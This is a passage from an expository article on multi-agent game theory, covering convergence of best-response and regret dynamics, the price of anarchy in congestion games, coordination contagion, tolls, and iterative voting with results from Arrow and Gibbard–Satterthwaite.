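Computing an equilibrium directly, so that a designer could tell the agents where to go, is also hard. Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game belongs to a class of problems called PLS (polynomial local search), where the task is to find a solution with no better neighbour. For any proposed solution, a computer can quickly evaluate it and quickly either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. Fabrikant and colleagues showed that the congestion problem is PLS-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody knows such a method. In the special case of road networks where all drivers share the same origin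 and destination, a central planner can find an equilibrium quickly, but drivers who adjust one at a time may not.

Agents can save time by ignoring small gains. In a game with an exact potential, if total costs start at a million and no agent moves for a gain of less than 1,000, there can be at most 1,000 moves. At the end, every agent is within 1,000 of its best response. This loss is small relative to the total but may be large for an agent whose own cost is 1,200.

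### When agents don't know what the others want

In the colouring game, an agent needs to know its neighbours' colours but not their preferences. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that, under certain conditions, no rule that relies on other agents' actions but not their preferences leads to equilibrium in every game.

Their agents adjust their strategies continuously, and a strategy may be a set of odds for choosing among actions. Write x for everyone's current strategies and u_i for agent i's payoff function. Agent i's strategy changes at the rate

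dx_i/dt = F_i(x; u_i).

Hart and Mas-Colell call an adjustment process uncoupled if each agent's rule may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Their theorem applies to uncoupled processes that are deterministic and smooth, have no memory beyond the current strategies, and return to equilibrium at an exponential rate after small disturbances. Among games with exactly one Nash equilibrium, there are some for which no such process converges to equilibrium from every starting point, both in the game itself and in all the games with nearly identical payoffs. The theorem does not assume that agents best-respond or try to improve their payoffs, so more sophisticated adjustment rules of this type fail as well.

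One of their proofs uses three players who each choose left or right. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. If every mismatch pays 1, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose left with probability 1/2. Suppose player 3 instead earns 1.1 for choosing left when player 1 chooses right. Player 3 will randomise only if both actions pay the same on average, which requires player 1 to choose left with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs, about which player 1 knows nothing.

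The process can rest at the new equilibrium only if player 1 stays at 52% when the others are at 50%. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so it will also stay at 52% in the original game, where it should return to 50%. The same is true of any small displacement and of each player, so the matrix that describes how the players react to small displacements has zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues therefore add up to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, as stability requires.

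Despite this result, uncoupled processes do reach equilibrium in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in two-player potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that an agent who knows that a game belongs to such a family already knows something about the others' payoffs.

It also doesn't cover agents who move at random or remember the past. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, consider both possibilities for agents who act in separate rounds. Randomness isn't enough if agents remember only the last round. In one example, two players play matching pennies with a third option added. Each earns 1 if both choose the third option, but if only one does, that player earns nothing and the other earns 1. The only pure equilibrium is for both to choose it. But a player who is already best-responding has to stay put, because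 the other player's payoffs might make the current choices the only pure equilibrium. At least one player is best-responding at every combination, so they never switch to the third option together. If one switches alone, the other is already earning 1 and stays put, so they can't reach the equilibrium from any other combination.

In any game with a pure equilibrium, agents who remember only the last two rounds will eventually find one and stay there if they follow a simple rule. An agent repeats its action if no one changed actions between those two rounds and its own action is a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. But this can take a long time. If ten agents have two actions each and there is only one pure equilibrium, they have to hit on it by chance in two consecutive rounds, which takes about a million rounds on average.

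### Learning from regret

A less demanding type of equilibrium is within reach of agents who know only their own payoffs. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution p and privately tells each agent its part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain on average by disobeying. In symbols, for every agent i, every action a_i it might be told to take and every alternative b,

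Σ p(a_i, a_−i) [u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(b, a_−i)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do. A traffic light works in this way, since a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to have red. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which the agents' actions happen to be independent.

Agents can approach correlated equilibrium without a mediator by learning from regret. For all the rounds in which it chose action *a*, an agent calculates how much more it would have earned by choosing *b*. In a procedure that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, if this regret is positive, an agent that has just played *a* switches to *b* with a probability proportional to the regret. Otherwise it repeats *a*. If every agent does this, regrets shrink towards zero and the record of what the group has played approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The agents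 need no outside signal because they all observe the same history.

The two neighbours who keep changing colour together have a lot to regret. Whenever one of them chose red, so did the other, so choosing blue on those rounds would have avoided every clash. The players who cycle in matching pennies have no such regret, because a player who showed heads faced heads and tails equally often. Each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time, as if both players had tossed fair coins, yet they never stop switching. Under no-regret learning, the long-run frequency of actions settles, but the actions themselves may keep changing. This may be good enough for commuters, who choose a route every day, but it doesn't help aircraft that have to agree once on a single plan.

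### Agents with limited abilities

Some agents can't carry out every strategy the game allows. A robot may have a broken part, or its designer may have simplified what it has to learn. In *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, Bowling and Veloso (2004) ask whether such agents still have an equilibrium. In a restricted equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best of those it can carry out, given what the others do. Bowling and Veloso describe their approach as mainly procedural in Simon's sense, because they take the agents' learning methods and simplifications as given and ask what behaviour results.

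A restricted equilibrium need not exist. In rock-paper-scissors, agents who can't randomise have nine possible combinations of actions, and in each of them somebody wants to change. Agents who keep best-responding will then never settle, however well they learn. A one-shot game does have a restricted equilibrium if each agent can carry out any mixture of the strategies available to it. This condition isn't enough in games that move between several situations, or states. Bowling and Veloso give an example with no restricted equilibrium, in which each agent has to choose its actions with the same probabilities in every state. One agent does well if it always goes left or always goes right, but if it mixes the two evenly, it will often go left in one state and then right in the next, where left would have been better.

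Local best responses are more likely to settle down in teams, where all agents receive the same payoff. Some joint strategy within the agents' abilities gives the highest common payoff, and no agent can improve on it alone. The common payoff is a potential function, because any change that raises one agent's payoff raises it by the same amount.

Even when limited agents settle, the result may be bad for them. Bowling and Veloso had two learning programs play rock-paper-scissors and required one of them to choose paper exactly half the time. They did not tell the other program about this limit. Both converged to the restricted equilibrium, in which the limited program loses an average of a sixth of a point per round, whereas it would have broken even without the limit.

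### Accepting nearly the best

Agents who accept a nearly best reply have more places to stop, as in the shekel game. Pradelski and Tarbush also prove that such agents usually reach one. In their process, agents become active at random times. An active agent looks at the others' current choices and picks at random from its k best replies, but keeps its own choice if theirs haven't changed since it last looked. If every agent picks from at least its two best replies, the process settles in nearly all games, and exceptions become exponentially rarer as the number of agents grows. In the shekel game, asking for 20 is always the best or second-best reply, so the players eventually stop with both asking for 20, or with one asking for 20 and the other for 19.

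"Nearly all games" here means nearly all the ways agents could rank the possible outcomes, and the games people actually play are not a random sample of those rankings. The standard can also be very weak. An agent with only two options, like those in the two-colour ring, accepts both if it accepts its second-best reply.

Pradelski and Tarbush also show, without counting games, that a satisficing equilibrium must exist if agents' rankings of their options stay close to those of a single common ordering. Suppose that firms choose between production processes and prefer those whose inputs few other firms use. This is a potential game. If each firm also slightly prefers to use the same process as one particular competitor, a pure Nash equilibrium may no longer exist, but some combination of choices will still give every firm its best or second-best option.

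### Guessing from the outcome

Agents that can't see the others' choices have to guess them, and how they guess affects whether their choices settle down. Lucet and colleagues repeat their round robin analysis with agents who see only which items each agent received. Each agent works out which rankings from the others could have produced that allocation. An optimistic agent then submits the ranking with the best possible outcome.

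Suppose that agent 1 values b, a and c at 3, 2 and 1, and agent 2 prefers a to b and b to c. With honest rankings, agent 1 picks b, agent 2 takes a, and agent 1 also receives c, for a total of 4. Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 2 prefers b or c. If agent 2 prefers c, agent 1 could pick a first and still get b later, for a total of 5. It tries this, but agent 2 takes b, leaving agent 1 with a and c, worth 3. From this result, agent 1 concludes that agent 2 might not want a, so it ranks b first again. This cycle can repeat for ever, although agent 2 never changes its ranking. Agents who treat all possible rankings as equally likely and maximise their average payoff can also cycle.

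Cautious agents change their ranking only if the change could help and couldn't hurt, whatever the others may have submitted. Lucet and colleagues prove that no departure from an honest ranking passes this test, because every lie that would help against some possible rankings would hurt against others. The process therefore ends before anyone makes a change. In the four-item example, a cautious agent 1 would keep b and a, worth 6, although it could get 7 by ranking d first, because it doesn't know enough about the others' rankings to rule out a loss.

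All these agents forget earlier rounds. An optimist that remembered them would know that ranking a first had brought it only 3, and would have little reason to try it again while agent 2 kept the same ranking. Lucet and colleagues leave open whether memory would end the cycles when several agents change their rankings at once.

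## How good are the outcomes for the group?

Agents can stop switching at an outcome that is bad for the group. The six agents in the two-colour ring got stuck with two avoidable clashes. Computer scientists measure such losses by the price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that a planner could achieve by telling every agent what to do.

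The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel between the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so every driver takes it and everyone needs an hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, the other half would need only 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45 minutes. No other split does better, because the average, x² + (1 − x), is lowest at x = 1/2. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3, so the optimality gap (the percentage by which total travel time exceeds the lowest possible) is 33%.

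If drivers each take their fastest route, their total travel time is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible on any road network, as long as travel times rise linearly with traffic and no single driver affects them noticeably. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) examines what changes if drivers also accept slightly slower routes. Suppose a trip passes through ten of Pigou's pairs of roads in a row. If everyone takes the narrow road each time, the trip takes 10 hours. Now suppose each driver takes the wide road once, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each pair. The narrow roads then carry 90% of the traffic, and the trip takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who took only narrow roads would need 9 hours. Each driver's route is therefore about 1% slower than the fastest available, but 9% faster than when everyone took only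 narrow roads.

More generally, if travel times are linear and drivers accept routes up to a small fraction ε slower than the fastest, total travel time can differ from its equilibrium value by a fraction of up to about √ε. A 1% tolerance can therefore raise or lower the total by about 10%. A navigation app could use this tolerance to steer drivers toward routes that reduce total travel time, but drivers left to themselves might drift toward routes that increase it.

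### When each agent adds to the congestion

Losses can be larger when there are only a few agents. Suppose three agents each have a main road and a side road of their own, and every road takes as many minutes as it has users. An agent can use its own two roads, or take a detour over the other two agents' main roads and the next agent's side road. If all three stay on their own roads, each needs 2 minutes. If all three take the detour, each main road has two users and each side road has one, so each agent needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. If one agent then switched back to its own roads, it would share its main road with two others and its side road with one, so it would still need 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. No agent gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, and each trip takes 5/2 times as long as in the best outcome.

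No congestion game with linear costs does worse than 5/2. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explains this bound with an argument that also covers agents who have not reached an equilibrium. Let C(s) be the total cost of a combination of actions s, and let s* be the best combination. Imagine that each agent in turn switches alone from s to its part in s*, and add up the costs that the switching agents would face. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all s and s*,

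Σ C_i(s_i*, s_−i) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

With linear costs, this holds for λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. If a road has z users in s and y users in s*, each of the y agents would share it with at most z others after switching alone, and y(z + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z² for whole numbers. At an equilibrium, no agent gains by its switch, so C(s) is no larger than the left-hand side. Therefore C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s), which rearranges to C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s*).

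The proof uses the equilibrium only to establish that agents would not gain by switching to their part in s*. Agents who learn from regret satisfy the same condition on average over many rounds, even if their choices never settle. In the limit, their average cost is therefore at most 5/2 times the lowest possible cost. The bound also weakens gradually for agents who are only close to equilibrium. If no agent's cost is more than 1.1 times what it would be after switching alone, the ratio is at most 2.9.

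The guarantee is weaker for agents who just best-respond to the current situation, because they may have plenty of regret. In congestion games, if the agent with the most to gain always moves next, the total cost exceeds roughly 5/2 times the optimum in only a limited number of steps. This number can be far smaller than the number of steps needed to reach equilibrium. Picking the next agent at random works almost as well. But if agents move in a bad order, it may take exponentially many steps before any useful guarantee applies. Some games without a potential function offer no such guarantee. Roughgarden cites examples by Mirrokni and Vetta in which k best-responding agents only reach outcomes worth 1/k of the optimum.

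Agents who all react at once can do far worse than any equilibrium. Suppose two identical roads each take x⁴ hours to drive when a share x of the drivers use that road. With half the drivers on each, the trip takes everyone a sixteenth of an hour. If they all take the same road and all switch to the empty one the next day, and keep doing this, the trip takes an hour every day, 16 times as long. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that common learning algorithms can produce losses of this size if they respond strongly to delays. Drivers who keep switching like this have regrets, since anyone who had stayed on one road would have had it to themselves every other day.

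### A worst case that is easy to leave

The three agents on the detour are indifferent between staying and going back. If one of them goes back, either of the others can save 2 minutes by doing the same, and they soon reach the best outcome. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any congestion game that attains the worst possible ratio for its class, every agent is likewise indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the best outcome. They conclude that such equilibria are probably rare, and that agents can avoid them by choosing at random among equally good actions. Piliouras and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for learning agents, which move away from the equilibria in the textbook examples even if they start nearby. The 5/2 bound therefore poorly predicts how much agents will typically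 lose.

The ratio also depends on how one measures costs. If each of the three agents received a fixed rebate worth 1.9 minutes, none would behave differently, but each agent's cost would be 3.1 minutes in the bad equilibrium and 0.1 at the optimum, a ratio of 31. The 5/2 bound doesn't cover such cases because it holds only for costs of the form ax + b with neither a nor b negative. Real costs may not meet this condition. A machine might need 1 second per task with one user and 2 more seconds for each further user, which gives 2x − 1 seconds with x users. Piliouras and colleagues show that the price of anarchy has no upper limit once b may be negative, even if all actual costs are positive.

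### How the worse convention spreads

Agents who want to match their neighbours can get stuck more firmly, because each of them would lose by leaving a bad outcome alone. Suppose the agents on a ring each choose A or B, use the same action with both neighbours, and add up the two payoffs:

| | Neighbour plays A | Neighbour plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | 6 | 7 |

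Each agent earns 20 if everyone plays A and 14 if everyone plays B. Both outcomes are equilibria. But an agent with one neighbour playing A and one playing B earns 10 from A and 13 from B, so one neighbour playing B is enough to make B the local best response.

If two adjacent agents in a ring of A-players play B, neither switches back, because each has the other as a B-playing neighbour. The A-players on either side now have one B-playing neighbour each, so they switch to B, and then their own neighbours do the same. In a ring of 101 agents, B takes over within 50 rounds if everyone revises in every round. Every agent ends up with 14 instead of 20, although each switch raised the payoff of the agent that made it. A cannot spread through a ring of B-players, because the agents at the ends of any row of A-players, however long, have a B-playing neighbour and switch to B.

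B spreads because it is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for an agent that thinks its opponent equally likely to play either action (6.5 against 5). How much the group would gain from A does not affect this. If two A-players earned 100 each and B earned 97 against A, an agent with one neighbour of each kind would still prefer B, by 104 to 100, and the ring would end up with 14 per agent instead of 200. The same can happen with people. *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment in which people who played a three-player game in fixed groups quickly settled on the outcome that paid more, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

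*Contagion* (Morris, 2000) examines how the spread of an action depends on the network. In the example, B is a best response if at least 4/11 of an agent's neighbours play it, or about 36%. Morris defines a network's contagion threshold as the highest such fraction at which an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population. On a line, the threshold is 1/2, so B spreads. On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, the threshold is 1/4, so B does not spread. An A-player next to a straight front of B-players has one B-player among its four neighbours and needs two to switch. If diagonal neighbours also count, the A-player has three B-players among its eight neighbours, or 37.5%, so B spreads.

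No network has a threshold above 1/2, so an action that isn't risk-dominant, such as A, can never spread from a finite starting group. But A can survive in a group whose members deal mostly with each other, provided at least 7/11 of each member's neighbours belong to the group. *Interactive contagion* shows that B can also spread when agents choose their first actions at random, with some chance of B. If agents interact with their nearest neighbours, a large enough population ends up playing B, because separate patches of B-players help each other to grow.

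### What rare mistakes do

Two adjacent B-players could appear by mistake. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, studied populations whose members usually best-respond but occasionally choose another action. Such errors eventually end any convention, but as they become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the conventions that take the most errors to upset. Economists call these conventions stochastically stable.

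Suppose that each of 101 agents deals with all the others. If all play A, it takes 37 simultaneous errors to make B the best response, whereas it takes 64 to get from B to A. B is therefore the stochastically stable convention, although coordinating on A gives a higher payoff. But if each agent errs in 1% of rounds and corrects itself at once, the population would take more than 10⁴⁵ rounds on average to move from A to B. If the agents instead deal only with their two neighbours on a ring, two adjacent errors are enough, which happens about once every hundred rounds. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) argues that a large population that mixes uniformly mostly keeps whichever convention it already has, while agents with few neighbours can reach the long-run outcome soon enough for it to matter.

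*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010), following Bergin and Lipman, explains that the long-run prediction also depends on when agents make mistakes. Agents who earn more may be more careful. If agents err with probability ε under the B convention but only ε² under the A convention, the 37 errors needed to leave A are about as unlikely as 74 errors under B. Leaving B takes only 64, so A becomes the long-run outcome. These error rates don't make A the long-run outcome on a large ring, where leaving A takes at most two errors and leaving B takes about one error for every two agents.

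Copying whoever has the highest payoff requires less knowledge of the game than best response, but it can be better for the group. Weidenholzer describes models in which copying leads the population to the convention with the higher payoff. Agents can also do better if they are free to move, because when a B-player arrives, they can leave for a place where people play A instead of switching to B themselves.

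### Log-linear learning

Errors are more useful if agents rarely make errors that greatly reduce their payoffs. In log-linear learning, agents revise one at a time and use the logit formula, so the probability that an agent chooses an action falls steeply with the payoff the agent loses by choosing it. Blume showed in 1993 that in a potential game, the long-run share of time that agents spend at a combination of actions a is proportional to exp(P(a)/η), where P is the potential and η is the amount of noise. With little noise, they spend nearly all their time where P is highest.

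In the two-colour ring, P is minus the number of clashes. Six agents would spend about 78% of their time without clashes if η = 0.5, and 99.5% if η = 0.25. They no longer get stuck, but they never settle permanently.

The outcome with the highest potential can be worse for the group than another outcome. In the ring with A and B, a link between two A-players adds 10 − 6 = 4 to the potential, which is what either player would lose on that link by switching. A link between two B-players adds 7, and a mixed link adds nothing. For 100 agents, the potential is 700 if all play B and 400 if all play A, so log-linear learning favours B, as the simpler errors do. It is sure to favour the best outcome for the group only if the potential and the group's total payoff are highest at the same outcome, as in a team whose members all receive the same payoff. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning* (2023)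 extends the method to teams whose situation changes from round to round.

Lowering η also makes the agents more accurate but slower. An agent that switches to B alone in an all-A ring lowers its payoff by 8, so it does this only about once in 3,000 revisions if η = 1, and about once in 9 million if η = 0.5. The standard analysis assumes that agents take turns, can choose any of their actions at each revision, and know the payoff from each. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, examine how far a designer can relax such assumptions while the agents still favour the highest potential.

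### Letting small groups move together

A designer can also allow several agents to change their actions at once. In *Quality Guarantees on K-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Pearce and Tambe (2007) study teams that want to maximise a total reward, and call an outcome k-optimal if no group of k or fewer agents can raise the total by changing together. The two-colour ring with two clashes is 1-optimal but not 2-optimal, because the first and last agents can remove both clashes by switching together.

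Their guarantee does not depend on the size of the rewards, provided that none is negative. Take a ring of n agents in which each link brings a reward that depends on the actions at its two ends. Let R be the total in a k-optimal outcome and R* the highest possible total. Now consider each of the n groups of k adjacent agents, and suppose that one group at a time switches to its part in the best outcome. For any given link, k − 1 of these groups contain both ends, so the link earns its reward from the best outcome. Another n − k − 1 groups contain neither end, so the link keeps its present reward. In the remaining two cases it earns at least zero. Since no group can raise the total above R,

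nR ≥ (k − 1)R* + (n − k − 1)R, and hence R ≥ R*(k − 1)/(k + 1).

In a ring of any size, pairs guarantee a third of the best total and groups of three guarantee half. If any two agents may be linked, the guarantee for n agents and groups of size k is (k − 1)/(2n − k − 1). For ten agents, this is only 1/17 with pairs and 2/7 with groups of five.

In the ring with A and B, escaping from all-B takes a group of four. When four adjacent agents switch to A, the total payoff rises by 6 on each of the three links inside the group and falls by 8 on each of the two links at its edges, so the ring gains 2. With three agents, the ring would lose 4. But the payoffs of the two agents at the ends of the group drop from 14 to 10. These agents will agree to switch if they care about the total, as members of a team do, but self-interested agents would want compensation.

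Larger groups also need much more information. Someone has to know the payoffs of all members and of the neighbours they affect, and compare the possible joint changes. Four agents with two actions each have 16 combinations, while ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion.

### Changing the payoffs

The other remedy still lets each agent best-respond alone but changes its incentives. On Pigou's roads, a driver on the narrow road ignores the delay she causes others. Suppose she has to pay a toll equal in value to that delay, which is x hours when a share x of the drivers use the road. Her travel time and toll on the narrow road are then worth 2x hours in total, compared with 1 hour on the wide road, so drivers split evenly between the two. To set this toll, the designer needs to know how traffic affects travel time on that road and how much drivers value their time, but nothing about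 the rest of the network.

Such tolls can backfire when there are only a few agents. If each of the three agents is charged for the delay it causes on every road it uses, the detour costs an agent 7 and going back alone costs 8. An agent that was indifferent before now has a reason to stay. Each agent correctly sees that going back alone would raise the total from 15 minutes to 16, but the total would fall to 6 if all three went back. Hill and colleagues compare several kinds of toll and note that even the best leave some inefficiency. They also note that tolls based only on a road's own cost function give similar guarantees to tolls that require information about the whole system.

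For the ring with A and B, the designer could pay each agent its marginal contribution, which is the group's total payoff minus what the total would be without that agent. Piliouras and colleagues point out that engineers of multi-agent systems use this method and call it Wonderful Life Utility. An agent's contribution is what it and its two neighbours earn on their shared links. A link between two A-players earns 20, a link between two B-players earns 14, and a mixed link earns 6. An agent with one neighbour of each kind now gets 20 + 6 = 26 from playing A and 6 + 14 = 20 from playing B. This makes A the contagious action, so two adjacent A-players can convert a ring of B-players. The group's total payoff is now the potential, so log-linear learning also favours all-A.

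All-B is still an equilibrium, so agents who start there and never make mistakes will stay there. In some games, the total never falls when agents add something, and each addition is worth less the more there already is. Firms choosing where to build facilities are an example. Roughgarden's smoothness argument shows that with marginal contributions, every equilibrium of these games achieves at least half of the highest total. The ring is not one of these games because an A-player is worth more when there are other A-players nearby.

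To compute an agent's marginal contribution, the designer has to know the payoffs of both the agent and its neighbours. This is easy if the agents are programs whose payoffs the designer wrote. But firms and drivers would have to report their own payoffs, and they may gain by lying.

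## How does it compare with voting?

The agents stuck on B in the ring example can't move to A by switching one at a time, but they could by voting. If they voted on whether the whole ring should change to A, every agent would vote yes, and each would earn 20 instead of 14.

Voting also gives the group one binding decision after a fixed number of rounds, often a single round, provided there is a rule for breaking ties. Every ballot has the same weight. Agents that best-respond may instead cycle, and if they do stop, the outcome can depend on who moved first or who has which neighbours.

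The result of a vote need not be a Nash equilibrium, though, so someone may have to enforce it. If the two spring owners vote to sell 3 each, either can still gain by selling 4 while the other sells 3.

A ballot also doesn't show how much an agent cares. In the two-agent auction example, option 1 costs the agents 10 and 7, and option 2 costs them 4 and 9. Each agent votes for the option that costs it less, so the vote is tied. If a coin toss decides, the expected total cost is (17 + 13)/2 = 15, compared with 13 for option 2, an optimality gap of about 15%.

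Adding a third voter can make the outcome worse. Suppose the third agent's cost is 5 under option 1 and 6 under option 2. Option 1 now wins by two votes to one, even though its total cost is 22 and option 2's is 19. Compared with option 2, the first agent's cost is 6 higher, while the other two agents' combined cost is only 3 lower. The first agent never consented to this, and majority rule gives it neither a veto nor compensation.

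### What a designer can ask agents to report

With three or more options, a designer could ask agents to rank them all and then combine the rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on how well this can work. Suppose a finite number of agents, at least two, may rank the options in any way, and a rule turns every combination of their rankings into a complete group ranking without cycles. Suppose also that the group ranks x above y whenever every agent does, and that the group's order of x and y depends only on how each agent orders those two. Then the rule makes one agent a dictator, which means the group ranks any option x above any other option y whenever that agent does.

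Nine agents with these rankings show what goes wrong:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Here each option has three, so A wins if ties go to the earlier letter. If one of the two B-C-A agents moved C above B, C would win instead, with four first places, even though no agent had changed its order of A and C. Majority votes on each pair of options would avoid this problem but may not produce a ranking. If three agents rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

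Arrow's theorem holds even when everyone ranks the options honestly. A designer who wants a group ranking every time, respects unanimity and rejects dictatorship has to let the group's order of two options depend on a third. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result. The theorem applies to rankings, so a designer could avoid it by asking agents for their costs in a common unit and adding them up. In the auction example, this would select option 2, but the second agent could prevent that by claiming that option 2 costs it 100 instead of 9.

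Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) showed that rankings are open to the same abuse. Suppose a rule picks exactly one winner from the reported rankings without using chance, agents may hold any strict ranking, and at least three options can win. Then either the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular agent's favourite among the possible winners always wins, or there is at least one situation in which some agent gets an outcome it prefers by misreporting its ranking. In the table, a B-C-A agent that pretends to like C best gets its second choice instead of its last.

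The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't imply that agents can often gain by lying, or that they will know when they can. A designer can also prevent such gains in some cases. With only two options, no agent can gain by lying under majority voting. With more, the designer can pick an agent at random and let it choose, which gives no agent a reason to lie but ignores the preferences of all the others. Some rules also give agents no reason to lie if their preferences are of a restricted kind. Suppose three agents want a room at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from its ideal. If the rule selects the middle request, the agent that wants 25 can't raise the temperature by asking for 40.

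### Ballots as best responses

If agents are going to adjust their ballots anyway, a designer can let them do it openly. In iterative voting, agents cast ballots, see the tally, and may then change their votes one at a time. Each change is a local best response to the current tally. The option that leads when nobody wants to change wins.

Suppose the nine agents in the table start with honest plurality ballots, so that A wins on the tie-break. If a C-B-A agent moves first, it switches to B, which then leads with 4 votes to A's 3 and C's 2. No other agent can get a result it prefers by switching, so B wins. But if a B-C-A agent moves first, it switches to C, which takes the lead with 4 votes. The B-A-C agent responds by switching to A, which ties with C and wins on the tie-break. The remaining B-C-A agent then switches to C, which wins by 5 to 4. C would beat either rival in a two-way vote,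 but B wins three times out of five if the first mover is chosen at random from the five agents that can gain by switching.

*Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2010) proved that this process reaches a Nash equilibrium from any starting ballots if agents move one at a time, their votes have equal weight, a fixed order breaks ties, and any agent that changes its vote switches to its favourite among the options it can make win.

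The proof is simplest when agents start with honest ballots, and *Iterative Voting* (Meir, 2017) gives a short version. No agent ever leaves the current winner, so the leading score never falls. If one extra vote can't make an option win, no agent moves to it, so it stays out of reach. Each move therefore takes an agent to an option it likes less than the one it leaves. With m options, an agent can move at most m − 1 times, so n agents make at most n(m − 1) moves. For nine agents and three options, the limit is 18.

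The last of the four conditions matters because an agent may have several ways to get the same winner. Suppose one agent always votes for A. A second prefers A to B to C but votes for B, and a third prefers C to B to A and votes for C. A wins the three-way tie. The third agent then switches to B, which takes the lead. The second could restore A either by voting for A or by voting for C, which recreates the tie. If it votes for C, the third agent switches to C, the second goes back to B, and the cycle starts again. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016), in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, call a vote for the new winner a direct reply, and prove that agents who make only direct replies can't cycle.

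Relaxing the other conditions can also prevent convergence. Three agents with differently weighted votes may cycle even from honest ballots. If ties are broken at random, convergence is certain from honest ballots but not from every starting point. Agents who return to their honest vote whenever doing so doesn't change the result may also never settle. Agents who move simultaneously can get stuck like the neighbours who keep changing colour together. Suppose C has two fixed votes, one agent ranks A-B-C and another ranks B-A-C. Each can defeat C by joining the other, so both switch, find they have only traded places, and switch again.

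In large elections this problem is rarer. Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, study voters who all respond to the same poll at once. Each voter allows for a tiny chance that any other ballot will change, and so votes with the most likely close race in mind. If voters start by voting honestly and the top two candidates are at least four votes ahead of the rest, then after one revision everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer, and nobody changes their vote again. When preferences are random, the chance that the poll is too close for this result to apply falls at least as fast as 1/√N for N voters. But close elections with three candidates can cycle. In one example, 21 voters' ballots repeat every six rounds, and larger electorates can have longer cycles.

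### Voters who know the tallies only roughly

Best response gives little guidance to a voter in a large election, because one ballot almost never changes the result. Nearly any combination of ballots is then a Nash equilibrium, even one in which everyone votes for the candidate they like least. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) suggests a rule for voters who treat a poll as only approximately right.

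Suppose a poll gives A 45 votes, B 40 and C 15, and a voter prefers C to B to A. She thinks each candidate's score could be wrong by up to r votes, but she attaches no probabilities to the errors. Voting for B locally dominates voting for C if the result is at least as good under every tally she considers possible and better under at least one. With r = 10, A and B might be tied, but C can't win, because C gets at most 25 votes and A gets at least 35. Voting for B can only help, so she switches to B. With r = 20, C might still win, so she stays with C. She also stays with C if r = 0, because she then believes her vote can't matter.

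If a voter's own candidate is too far behind, she can choose her favorite among the candidates within 2r votes of the leader, without examining every possible tally. The rule therefore suits people with the limits Simon had in mind, who can read a poll but can't calculate their chances of casting the deciding vote. The cautious agents in the round robin example followed a similar rule but never moved because they knew too little about each other, whereas a poll rules out enough possibilities for a cautious voter to act.

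Meir and colleagues prove that if all voters have the same uncertainty level r, start with honest votes and move one at a time, they settle after at most n(m − 1) moves. *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (Meir, 2018) proves that voters also settle when their uncertainty levels differ and they start from any ballots. This convergence also holds when groups of voters move at once, in a model where each voter is a negligible part of the electorate.

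In simulations with 108 ways of generating preferences, Meir and colleagues found that strategic voting was most common at intermediate levels of uncertainty. At that point, more than 75% of voters typically ended up voting for one of two candidates, a pattern known as Duverger's law. The winners were also better by most measures than the winners under honest plurality voting. In data from three German pre-election polls, nearly all supporters of the third candidate stopped voting for that candidate. In one of the three cases, this changed the winner to the candidate who would have beaten each rival in a two-way vote.

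### How good is the final winner?

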